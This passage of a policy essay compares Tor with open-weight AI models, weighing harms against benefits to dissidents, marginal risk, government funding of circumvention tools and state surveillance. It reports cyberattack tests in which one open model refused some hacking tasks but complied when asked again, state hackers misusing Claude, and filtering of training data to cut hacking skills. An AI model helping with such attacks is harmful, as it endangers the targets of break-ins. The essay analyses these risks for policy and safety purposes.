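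On an average day in an average country, about 6.7 per cent of Tor's users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8 per cent in countries rated free by Freedom House, an American group that grades political rights. It was 6.7 per cent in countries rated partly free and 4.8 per cent in those rated not free. Lindner concluded in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that more of Tor's potential harms occur in free and mostly rich countries, while people under repressive governments get a disproportionate share of its benefits.

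This average gives Liechtenstein as much weight as the United States. Lindner noted that Liechtenstein, New Zealand and some other small, free countries have few Tor users but an unusually high share who visit onion services, which raises the average for free countries. But the pattern also holds among the countries with the most users, where the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had somewhat higher shares than Iran, Russia and China.

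### Facebook has an onion site too

Isabela Bagueros, then the Tor Project's executive director, objected that the researchers had treated all onion traffic as illicit and all ordinary browsing as lawful. Facebook, the BBC, the *New York Times* and SecureDrop, which newspapers use to receive leaks, all had onion sites. She also complained that the paper did not describe its method in enough detail for others to check it. Lindner accepted that some onion sites are harmless and some ordinary sites do harm, but he thought it naive to doubt that most onion traffic goes to content that is bad for society.

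His confidence rests on earlier attempts to survey onion sites. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) cites a 2013 analysis that found child abuse material on 206 of 1,171 onion services, or 17.6 per cent. In 2015 Owenson, then publishing as Gareth Owen, and Nick Savage reported that more than 80 per cent of visits to onion services went to child abuse sites. Owenson cautioned that police, anti-abuse groups and automated attacks might have inflated this figure. Nobody can check it against a complete list of onion services, because only the owner of a service knows its address until she shares it.

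These errors affect the comparison between countries only if they are larger in some countries than in others. An Iranian who read the BBC on its onion site counted towards the potential harm, while an American who shopped on Amazon through Tor counted towards the benefit. In 2018 about 10 per cent of the sites people reached through Tor were on amazon.com. Both errors would make the published difference between free and unfree countries smaller than the real one. But the method also misses crimes that people commit through ordinary websites, such as the Harvard student's bomb threats, and nobody knows where those are most common.

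The study also recorded where users were, not where victims were. If a man in Germany watches videos of child abuse, he adds to Germany's share, even if the child lives in the Philippines. The figures are good evidence that Tor users in free countries visit onion services somewhat more often, but they don't establish that most of the harm occurs in free countries.

### Need and opportunity

An earlier study, *Tor, what is it good for?* (Jardine 2016), compared political repression with Tor use in 157 countries between 2011 and 2013. It measured use as connections per 100,000 internet users, through both public relays and bridges. Tor use tended to be highest in the most and least repressive countries and lower in those between. One might expect the opposite, because people in the harshest states may be too frightened to use Tor and people in the freest may have no reason to.

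Jardine explained this with two opposing influences. As a government becomes more repressive, its citizens have more need for anonymity but less opportunity to get it, because the government blocks Tor or punishes people who use it. People in free countries use Tor because they can do so easily and with little risk. In very repressive countries, many people use it despite the risk because their need is so great. In the countries between, neither influence is strong. Connection records don't show why people connected, so he left this explanation for others to test. Some users in free countries may be criminals, and some may use Tor partly to provide cover for people who need it more.

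### Whose losses count?

A German minister deciding what to do about Tor will hear from German police and from the parents of abused German children. A woman in Tehran who reads foreign news through Tor can't vote in Germany, so the German government has little reason to give much weight to her benefit. Her own government considers her reading harmful and wants to prevent it. The United States is a partial exception, because it has funded Tor partly to help foreign dissidents while its own police investigate crimes on the network. But different agencies do these jobs, and none of them has to decide whether Tor's benefits outweigh its harms.

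Open-weight models similarly help some people and harm others. A model that helps a Belarusian exile translate court records can also help someone break into an Ohio hospital's computers. A company usually decides whether to publish the model, and it's possible that neither the exile nor the hospital is its customer.

Jardine's remedy also works less well for open AI models. The FBI could take over Playpen because its members had to connect to a server. Someone who runs a model locally doesn't need to connect to one, so police may have no chance to catch him until he sends somebody the result or carries out an attack.

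### Marginal risk

In February 2024, supporters of open models had a good reply to such fears in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already poses. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock and so does the first page of a web search, publishing the chatbot adds very little risk.

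To estimate marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add, Kapoor and colleagues proposed starting with a particular threat, such as faked sexual images, instead of misuse in general. Researchers would then ask how much of that harm would happen without open models and how well existing defences work against it. They need those answers before they can judge what evidence there is that an open model makes things worse, and how hard the added harm would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had skipped the comparison with existing tools. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too, but were more worried about sexual images made without consent. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department adopted the same test and concluded that the evidence did not yet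 justify restricting open weights.

### Sexual images

There is evidence to support the worry about sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal in Britain. Offenders mostly ran versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on their own computers, where no company could detect or stop them. Tor makes forums like this one possible, so Tor and the open model helped the same offenders.

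Adults are victims too. In 2025 Will Hawkins and two colleagues at Oxford found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that retrain an open image model to depict a particular person. People had downloaded the add-ons almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the add-ons depicted women. A user could make an add-on on a home computer from about 20 photographs. Many were explicitly intended for making sexual images, although we can't know from the downloads what people made with them.

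People could fake such photographs before 2022, but doing it well took skill and time. Much of this harm is therefore marginal in Kapoor and colleagues' sense.

A closed model can also do this kind of damage. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. X made this worse by giving the tool to millions of people who would never have installed a model. X restricted the feature after an international outcry, but the developers of Stable Diffusion could not restrict copies people already had.

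### Cyberattacks

The 2024 judgement about hacking has held up badly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack took 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face's investigators used, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. On 70 shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it.

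An attempt on the network also cost less with the open models, at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude, though V4-Pro completed fewer steps. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers. V4-Pro refused a few of the shorter tasks but complied when asked again.

No search engine could plan and carry out an attack like this, so the marginal risk is now much larger when measured against the tools of early 2024. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and a test score doesn't measure how many real break-ins happen.

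Nobody has a reliable count of attacks with open-weight models. The best-documented cases involve closed models, because their makers can watch for misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. If the hackers had used an open-weight model on their own servers, investigators might have found the break-ins but probably not the model behind them. So a shortage of known cases is weak evidence that open models do little harm.

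### A model with fewer hacking skills

Moonshot tried to reduce this risk before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. It removed hacking material from the model's training text and from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It kept general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

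| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the hacking material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model was still very good at programming, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate test of coding agents. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, which probably explains why the cuts did not lower the model's score on the first test further.

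Moonshot could reduce its model's ability in one subject and leave the others largely alone. Tor's designers never had this option, because Tor's relays pass on encrypted traffic without reading it and so cannot carry news but refuse bomb threats. The designers could have left out onion services, which critics writing for Lawfare blame for spreading child abuse images and illegal drugs into every community, but that would have removed SecureDrop along with the drug markets.

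Filtering training data also tends to last longer than teaching a model to refuse. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked the knowledge after being retrained on 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, about the subject, but they could use such information when someone included it in a question. K3.1 Pro is probably easier to restore, since it already programs well and solves four-fifths of the tasks before any retraining.

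Defenders also lose something when models are restricted. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The skills that help attackers break into phones also help activists check whether their own phones have been hacked.

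### Small steps from a moving baseline

Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and by its own figures it avoided doing so. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model, though it would have scored higher without the cuts. Someone who could already download DeepSeek's model gained little hacking ability from Moonshot's release, so the release's marginal risk looks small.

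The result is very different if the comparison is with K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier and which solved a third of the tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that K3 was itself better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking in June. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open rival, every release can pass the test while the hacking ability available to everyone rises greatly within a year. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed date, or with the attacks that defenders can currently stop.

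Governments weigh these harms by their own priorities. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot may have been preparing for these rules. According to AsiaOne, the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Such a law is unlikely to give much weight to a dissident who needs help securing her phone.

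### The people helped

Nobody appears to have measured how much open-weight models benefit dissidents on a scale close to that of these studies of harm. AISI acknowledges that such models have real benefits, but it tested only hacking. The evidence on Tor is only slightly better. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson treated ordinary browsing as a rough sign of benefit, but they could not distinguish a journalist contacting a source from someone reading sports news.

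The harm from these tools is easier to count than the benefit. An analyst who finds an illegal image can add it to a total, but nobody can count the dissidents who avoided arrest because the police never learned their names. The benefit may still be large, but without a figure for it, anyone who says that open models help dissidents more than they harm other people is guessing, and so is anyone who says the opposite.

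Researchers can estimate how many people connect to Tor from each country because its relays handle their traffic. A model running on a laptop sends nothing to anyone, which protects dissidents from their governments but also prevents researchers from counting them.

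## What did government money do to internet freedom tools?

Few of the dissidents who depend on Tor could pay for it, and the US government has covered most of the cost for much of its history. American government money helped build tools that work, including Tor and Signal, but it also tied activists who accepted help to American foreign policy. In March 2025, an official cut off the main fund with a single letter. Open-weight models have much richer sponsors, mostly companies, but these sponsors could stop publishing new models at any time, and no internet freedom fund could afford to take their place.

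### From the Navy to the State Department

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory began work on onion routing, the layered encryption behind Tor, in the mid-1990s. They wanted to let government employees use public networks without revealing whom they were contacting. Tor's developers released its code under a free licence in 2004, and the nonprofit Tor Project has managed it since 2006.

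When Clinton promised support for such tools in January 2010, she gave reasons well beyond access to websites. She said that technology takes no side in the struggle for freedom but that the United States does. She hoped people would use the tools to promote democracy and human rights, and to build support for President Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Other officials described the policy more narrowly. Fontaine and Rogers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that officials spoke of freedom of the internet, not freedom via the internet, and denied having a broader strategy to spread democracy. Fontaine and Rogers thought officials should have such a strategy.

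Congress gave the State Department and the American aid agency USAID $76 million for internet freedom between 2008 and 2011, according to KENW (2012). In May 2010, for example, the State Department decided to give $1.5 million to the group that made Freegate, a tool for getting around internet censorship. The group was linked to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

The Open Technology Fund (OTF) began in 2012 as a programme of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, and became a separate nonprofit in 2019. Congress later wrote its duties into law. The law, as quoted in *Open Technology Fund v. Lake* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), requires OTF to develop tools that get around censorship, but also to help "maintain the technological advantage of the United States Government" over those who restrict the internet. Congress allocated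 OTF $43.5 million for 2024.

OTF's best-known investment was almost $3 million for Signal's developers between 2013 and 2016. In 2016 WhatsApp finished adding Signal's encryption to its messenger, which had about a billion users. OTF had spent about a third of a cent per WhatsApp user, although Signal had other donors and WhatsApp did much of the work.

### The software nobody had seen

Haystack, one of the most celebrated circumvention tools of 2010, put its users in danger. Austin Heap, a programmer in San Francisco, started it during the Iranian protests of June 2009. Other tools could hide which sites people visited, but censors might still notice that they were hiding something. Heap said Haystack would make forbidden traffic look like visits to harmless websites, and he told the BBC that it was completely secure. Morozov (2010) recounted in *The Great Internet Freedom Fraud* that news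 organisations around the world praised the tool and that the *Guardian* named Heap its innovator of the year.

Heap needed a licence to send software to Iran because of American sanctions. Clinton said in March 2010 that the government had issued one, though TechChange (2010) dates it to 14 April. A sanctions licence permits an export without certifying that the product works, but Heap presented his as further evidence of success, according to WNYC Studios, which admitted that it had joined in celebrating him.

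Hardly anyone outside the project had examined the program. Heap refused to hand out copies, saying the Iranian government could use them to defeat it. Kerckhoffs would have called this a bad sign, since a sound design should stay secure even if an enemy inspects it. Danny O'Brien, a digital rights campaigner, wrote on his blog, Oblomovka, that he had urged Heap as early as July 2009 to get an independent security audit. The Iranian blogger Arash Kamangir kept asking his contacts in Iran whether they had used Haystack, and none of them had managed to.

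In September 2010 Morozov published his doubts about Haystack, obtained a copy of the software and passed it to Jacob Appelbaum, a Tor developer. Appelbaum had already raised some concerns with Heap on Friday 10 September, and Heap had said he was shutting down Haystack's servers. On Sunday evening O'Brien watched Appelbaum use Haystack through those servers while Heap insisted on the phone that this was impossible.

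Appelbaum (2010) told a cryptography mailing list that he and his colleagues had analyzed Haystack in an afternoon. The program left clues that could reveal who was using it and what they had read, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Anticensorship Tool Proves Too Good to Be True* (2010). It also failed to get through Iran's firewall. Morozov would not describe the flaws because doing so might help the Iranian government find people who had tested the program.

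On Monday Heap told everyone with a copy to stop using it. Haystack's lead developer, Daniel Colascione, resigned and called the project a case of "hype trumping security". The advisory board also left. Heap had claimed 5,000 users by March 2010, but he seems to have recruited only a few dozen testers. But people had passed copies around, so nobody knew how to warn everyone who had one. O'Brien knew of no case in which Iran had pursued people for using other circumvention tools, and he guessed that most people who had Haystack were curious youngsters who wanted to use Facebook. Luck may therefore have kept the damage small.

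Nextgov's *Iran, State, an App and Fingerpointing* (2010) reported that much of the anger afterwards fell on the State Department, but nobody has shown that the department gave Haystack any money. Haystack's one sizeable known grant, of $50,000, came from an advocacy group. The government gave it permission and publicity, which reporters took as a sign that somebody had checked the software. If the government had offered Heap a grant on condition that he pass an audit, the auditors would probably have found the flaws within a day. The affair is therefore a better argument for strict funders than for keeping governments out, and OTF later paid for independent audits.

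### Help that looks like espionage

An interviewer on WNYC Studios told Heap that, after he got his licence, four of Iran's six state-run newspapers tried to portray him as an American spy. Heap was safe in California, but Sami Ben Gharbia, a Tunisian blogger living in the Netherlands, worried about people who were not. In an essay published by Nawaat in September 2010, he wrote that many activists now considered American support a "kiss of death".

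His clearest example is a Tunisian journalist and university teacher whom police arrested in May 2010, the day before a rally against internet censorship. They questioned her for seven hours about her online activities and her relations with the US embassy, which had invited her to watch Clinton's speech that January. They also told her that a workshop she had attended in Morocco, funded by a Washington nonprofit, could count as espionage. Tunisia had just made it a crime to contact agents of a foreign power to undermine the country, punishable by five to 20 years in prison.

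In 2009, American grantees held two workshops in Europe for about 12 young Iranians, and Ben Gharbia also taught at one of them. At least three of the Iranians were too afraid to go home afterwards, and another was arrested in Iran before escaping to Europe. Sponsors collected the names and contacts of people who attended such events and sometimes shared them with one another. Ben Gharbia feared that a government would get hold of one of these lists.

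Heap replied that Iran's newspapers call every activist a spy. Governments that want to jail someone can invent a foreign connection, so a real one may change little. But the workshop in the Tunisian case was real. American money probably matters most for people who have done nothing else a court could punish, and for their standing with their neighbours. The Egyptian activist Alaa Abd El Fattah told Ben Gharbia that accepting help from the government that financed Egypt's police would ruin an activist's credibility.

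### Whom Washington helped

Abd El Fattah wanted Washington to stop supporting the Egyptian government rather than pay its opponents. Ben Gharbia also objected to which countries got attention. He found that Tor, Psiphon and a third circumvention project tweeted mostly about Iran and China. Yet 41 per cent of the threats to bloggers that he and his colleagues had recorded came from the Arab world, where many governments were American allies. A Google executive told him his concern was paranoid but agreed that the United States pays more attention to countries with nuclear weapons.

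American companies also sold governments the means to censor. Tunisia, for example, filtered the web with SmartFilter, an American product. MacKinnon argued in *Preaching Internet Freedom, Practicing Surveillance* (2012) that Washington's own practices were helping unaccountable surveillance spread worldwide. Ben Gharbia thought US activists should campaign against exports of filtering software before asking for money for another circumvention tool. These are strong reasons to doubt Washington's sincerity, but they don't show that the tools were bad, since Tunisians still needed something like Tor to get past SmartFilter.

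Ben Gharbia expected money to change activists too. He thought the most successful Arab campaigns had relied on volunteers, and that grants would attract careerists and have good organisers spending their time on proposals and reports. In *Earth to DC; world doesn't want your piece of web imperialism*, Loewenstein quotes Morozov's complaint that Clinton's alliances with internet companies had made foreign governments more suspicious of internet freedom.

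### What could a funder control?

Tor publishes its code, so any weakness the US government paid to have hidden in it would have had to get past programmers in many countries who don't work for Washington. The best evidence that this didn't happen is a 2012 National Security Agency presentation called "Tor Stinks", which Edward Snowden leaked the following year. In it, the agency's analysts wrote that they would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time. The State Department was funding Tor while the NSA was struggling to break it.

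Open code does not stop a funder from deciding what work gets done. Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials* says that Tor and its community design and control their projects, but do so in response to particular funding opportunities. The State Department gave Tor about $2.1 million that year, including money for a project to improve access in China, Hong Kong and Tibet. Other grants paid for an Android app and for rewriting the relay software in a safer programming language, which helps users everywhere. So a government can influence which users Tor helps first, much as Ben Gharbia feared, without being able to spy on them.

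Tor has reduced this influence by finding other donors. In 2012 the US government provided well over half of its budget of about $2 million. The share was still 53.5 per cent in the year to June 2022, but it fell to 35 per cent two years later:

| Source of Tor's income, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US government | $2.56 million | 35% |
| Companies and other nonprofits | $1.57 million | 22% |
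| Foundations | $1.40 million | 19% |
| Individual donors | $1.10 million | 15% |
| Swedish government | $0.55 million | 8% |
| Income from an annual privacy conference | $0.11 million | 1% |

Donations from individuals are worth more to Tor than their size suggests because they come without conditions. Tor can spend them on an urgent repair when a government starts blocking it, without first looking for a grant that covers the work.

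### The letter of 15 March 2025

OTF depended on the American government much more than Tor did. Its money from Congress comes through the US Agency for Global Media. On 15 March 2025 Kari Lake, a senior adviser at the agency, wrote to say that OTF's grant was over. The same day, President Trump signed a law that continued OTF's funding.

OTF sued five days later. On 27 March, hours before a hearing, the agency withdrew the letter. It paid OTF for March, then stopped paying again, and by June it owed about $2.1 million. On 20 June, Judge Royce Lamberth ordered it to pay. The agency still maintained that the grant was in effect, a claim he called "to put it mildly, insincere". In November he ordered it to pay nearly $20 million more, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency's Payments* (2025).

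On 26 March 2026 Lamberth ruled that withholding the money was unlawful. The agency had to comply with appropriations and grant agreements that entitled OTF to $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). In April the government dropped an appeal against the November order. On 24 July both sides told the court that OTF had received its money for 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. The judge had not entered a final judgment by the end of July.

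OTF won, but it took sixteen months, and a small group that relies on a monthly payment can't pay its programmers while it waits. The ruling also protects only money that Congress has already set aside, so Congress could still give OTF nothing next year.

Other funding disappeared in 2025 too. A grant proposal called *Using Zcash in an internet freedom crowdfunding campaign* put the loss at tens of millions of dollars and warned that 150 projects might close. The applicants wanted money, so they had a reason to stress the danger. But they also said that Tor had remained stable, which suggests that its search for other donors had succeeded.

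### Small donors and difficult friends

In 2026 Tor tested whether crowdfunding could replace some of the lost grants. It raised money for ten other projects, including SecureDrop and Onion Browser, an app for using Tor on iPhones. According to Tor Project's *Funding internet freedom together*, 580 people gave $26,945, and sponsors, mostly from the cryptocurrency world, added $174,536.

Tor used quadratic funding to divide the sponsors' money. In the standard form of this method, the organisers calculate a score for each project by taking the square root of each donation, adding up the roots and squaring the total. Each project gets a share of the money in proportion to its score. A hundred donations of $1 produce a score of 10,000, while one donation of $100 produces a score of 100. In Tor's campaign, OnionShare raised $1,066 from about 50 donors and Miaan Group raised $2,628 from about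 20, but OnionShare's score was twice as high.

The method favours projects that many people already know. Onion Browser received $111,119, more than half of the total, while seven of the ten projects got the guaranteed minimum of $5,000. The campaign's total was less than half a per cent of OTF's allocation for 2024. Tor's donors could keep a small project going for a few months, but they couldn't replace the funding from Congress.

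Private sponsors also bring political problems. Tor sought support from companies partly to depend less on one government. One of them, the Swedish VPN company Mullvad, gives Tor money and develops a browser with it. In 2026 one of Mullvad's founders made a political donation that angered some of Tor's supporters, who asked how the partnership fitted Tor's commitment to human rights. Tor surveyed its staff, studied the consequences of ending the partnership, and found that it couldn't easily leave. On 9 October it announced in *A statement on the Tor Project's relationship with Mullvad* (2026) that the technical work would continue but that it had paused joint promotion. It also changed wording on its website that had suggested the two organisations shared the same values.

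### Who pays for open weights?

Training a leading AI model costs far more than anything OTF has paid for. By Stanley's figure, GPT-4 cost more than twice OTF's 2024 allocation. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) puts spending on new infrastructure by Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, at roughly $17 billion a year. That is nearly 400 times OTF's allocation, though much of Alibaba's spending goes on running services for customers.

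Companies give models away because they expect something in return. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's income from its own paid service has reportedly tripled since the model's release. A good open model can also help a Chinese start-up win investors and recruits. The start-up has too few chips to serve everyone who wants to use the model, so it loses little by letting others run it.

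Governments see open models as a source of influence. Sharma compares China's approach to open models with its export of telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, and mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Sharma expects free models to lead customers towards Chinese chips, cloud services and training in a similar way. She concedes that the comparison fails for the weights, because a country can keep copies of them for ever. At present a ministry can also switch to an American model within months.

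The White House took a similar view of American models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which said that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. This resembles Clinton's policy, except that the government now mostly hopes companies will provide the tools. Sharma complains that American laboratories treat open models as a side project, and that officials have put more effort into considering restrictions on Chinese ones.

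The foreign-agent problem is milder with a downloaded model than it was with a workshop, because someone who downloads Qwen doesn't apply for a grant or appear on a sponsor's list. But open code was the main protection against Tor's sponsors, and outsiders can't check a model's weights as thoroughly as they can check code.

### Will Beijing allow the next release?

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it chose. He warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's call for open source in July 2026. Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech, and Webster thinks officials haven't decided how to balance these with openness.

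He thinks a serious cyberattack, or proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, is more likely to change their minds than anything dissidents do. They can also watch what goes wrong with the more advanced American models before deciding about their own. Sharma adds that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models, and its draft rules on AI that generates malware also suggest a move toward tighter restrictions.

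Webster discounts dissidents because he thinks Chinese officials are confident, probably with good reason, that identity checks and surveillance would catch anyone who used a model to organise on a large scale. Officials can tolerate open models partly because they don't expect them to threaten the party, which is uncomfortable for anyone who sees these models as liberation technology. The State Department paid for Tor hoping it would help dissidents. The Chinese government, by contrast, would have a new reason to stop the releases if Chinese models began to noticeably help dissidents inside China.

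Companies may also stop releasing weights without being ordered to. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed in early 2026, mainly for business reasons, according to Webster. With Qwen 3.8, it again published the weights of its top model and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. Nobody outside Alibaba had a vote on these decisions, and people who had built their work around Qwen could only wait or switch to another developer's model.

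She would at least keep the version she had, whereas losing a grant can harm Tor's users within months, because Tor's disguises need constant repair. But if Tor's sponsors left, volunteers could still make the repairs, as they often have. If the companies stopped publishing models, a fund with OTF's budget could pay people to remove censorship from the last open models, test them and make them easier to use. The fund could not train competitive successors, and governments could still buy better closed models every year.

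## Who gained more, states or their opponents?

Governments and their opponents can download the same open model. Research on the internet suggests that citizens gained first and governments then caught up, mostly by using police, records and money that their opponents didn't have. AI as a whole will probably favour governments for the same reason. But a government that can already build or buy good models gains little when a company publishes another one, so open weights probably make the most difference to dissidents and poorer governments.

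### What Chinese censors deleted

Shirky thought cheap messaging mattered because it let people act together, and Chinese censors seem to have thought so too. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, on 85 topics ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Their software copied posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. Censors removed about 13 per cent, usually within a day.

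The researchers found 87 bursts of discussion, traced each to an event, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted at other times. When the event involved a protest, or someone who had organised one before, the share rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell by one point when people discussed a government policy and by four when they discussed other news. Censors also targeted pornography and criticism of censorship, but they deleted harsh attacks on the country's leaders no more often than other posts.

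Some of the deleted posts were not about politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors deleted posts about it. They also deleted local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's support and had once built an organisation with more than 400 members. In terms of Granovetter's model, the censors let people be angry but tried to stop them from seeing how many others were ready to act.

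*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account with a 2014 study by Qiuqing Tai, who argued that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two views may differ partly because Tai studied the instructions officials sent to the media, while King and colleagues studied what ordinary people posted. King and colleagues also couldn't count posts that people were too frightened to write, and fear may have suppressed more criticism than the censors did.

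This kind of censorship needed a lot of staff. Some websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and King and colleagues thought that no software of the time could have matched their accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) reported that software was assisting the censors and sometimes replacing them. Language models, including ones that anybody can download, can now decide fairly easily whether a post is about a particular protest.

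### Letting people online to watch them

In *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015), Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann compared authoritarian countries from the early 1990s to 2010. They found that the governments most determined to control public debate were more likely to introduce and expand the internet, and that its spread did not make countries more democratic. Their data stop just before the Arab uprisings, the cases cited most by people who expected the internet to spread democracy, but cover nearly two decades in which that prediction mostly failed.

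For *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes trained software to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the government in Syria's civil war into those that targeted a particular person and those, such as deaths from shelling, that did not. More of the killings were targeted where Syrians had good internet access, and the government killed more indiscriminately where access was poor. Gohdes argued that an open connection lets the security services learn who their opponents are and where to find them, while cutting it off stops opponents from organising but also deprives the government of that information.

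A government might leave the internet on in areas it controls, where it can also arrest people one at a time. Gohdes took account of which forces held each area, but nobody can fully separate the effect of internet access from the effect of territorial control during a war. Her finding still helps explain why governments keep the internet running most of the time. Iran's 88-day shutdown stopped its citizens from sending videos abroad, but also left the security services with fewer conversations to read.

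Xu Xu studied quieter repression in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). A ruler who doesn't know which citizens oppose him has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by spending on public services. If surveillance identifies the few who might lead a revolt, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties before and after they got digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on security rose, while provision of public goods fell. Surveillance can therefore hurt even people who never oppose the government, because the government has less reason to buy their loyalty. Karpa and colleagues build Xu's result into their model of authoritarian control.

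### What a review of 496 articles left out

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covered 496 articles on digital media and politics. Most linked greater use of digital media to more political participation, but also to lower trust in institutions and more polarisation. The gains in participation and knowledge often appeared in autocracies and new democracies, while the harms were clearer in established democracies. In an autocracy, it is hard to say whether falling trust is good or bad, since it may be the first step towards removing a bad government.

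Only 24 of the articles used methods that could distinguish causation from correlation. One found that internet access reduced support for Malaysia's authoritarian government, which supports Diamond's hunch about Malaysiakini. The reviewers found no causal study of political participation in the authoritarian countries of Africa or the Middle East. Manacorda and Tesei's work on African protests apparently didn't count, presumably because it concerned basic mobile phones, which don't use the internet.

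The reported benefits for democracy may also be somewhat overstated. On outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial effects and 33 harmful ones, while studies that did share their data reported 19 beneficial and 14 harmful.

The reviewed articles can't show who gained more, because the review left out institutions and political leaders' own use of digital media. A country could have both more protesters, as Russia did where VKontakte was popular, and police who find them faster, but the review would cover only the protesters.

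### Software and cameras

Economists call two things complements when having one makes the other more useful. Surveillance software, for example, is more useful to someone who has cameras, a register of faces and officers to send out, so two people with the same program can get very different amounts of use from it. Encryption is unusual because the complement it needs is a secret key, which anyone can generate on a phone for almost nothing.

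In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues measured this effect for facial recognition in China. They matched 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 to records of what local police bought. Police bought more facial recognition and more cameras in the three months after unrest in their area. In one contract from 2018, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

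The researchers used the weather to test whether the software worked. Police bought it where people were already protesting, so comparing places that had a lot of it with places that had little wouldn't have shown its effect. When protests are breaking out somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in. The researchers estimated how much unrest each area's weather should have produced, then checked whether the weather had less effect on unrest where the police had already built up more AI.

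An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, a typical difference between one area and another, cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks. The police seem to have needed both camera images and the software to search them.

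These estimates are rough. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, the effect of AI falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so forces that bought a lot of AI may also have changed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues ruled out several alternative explanations, including past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason China is stable.

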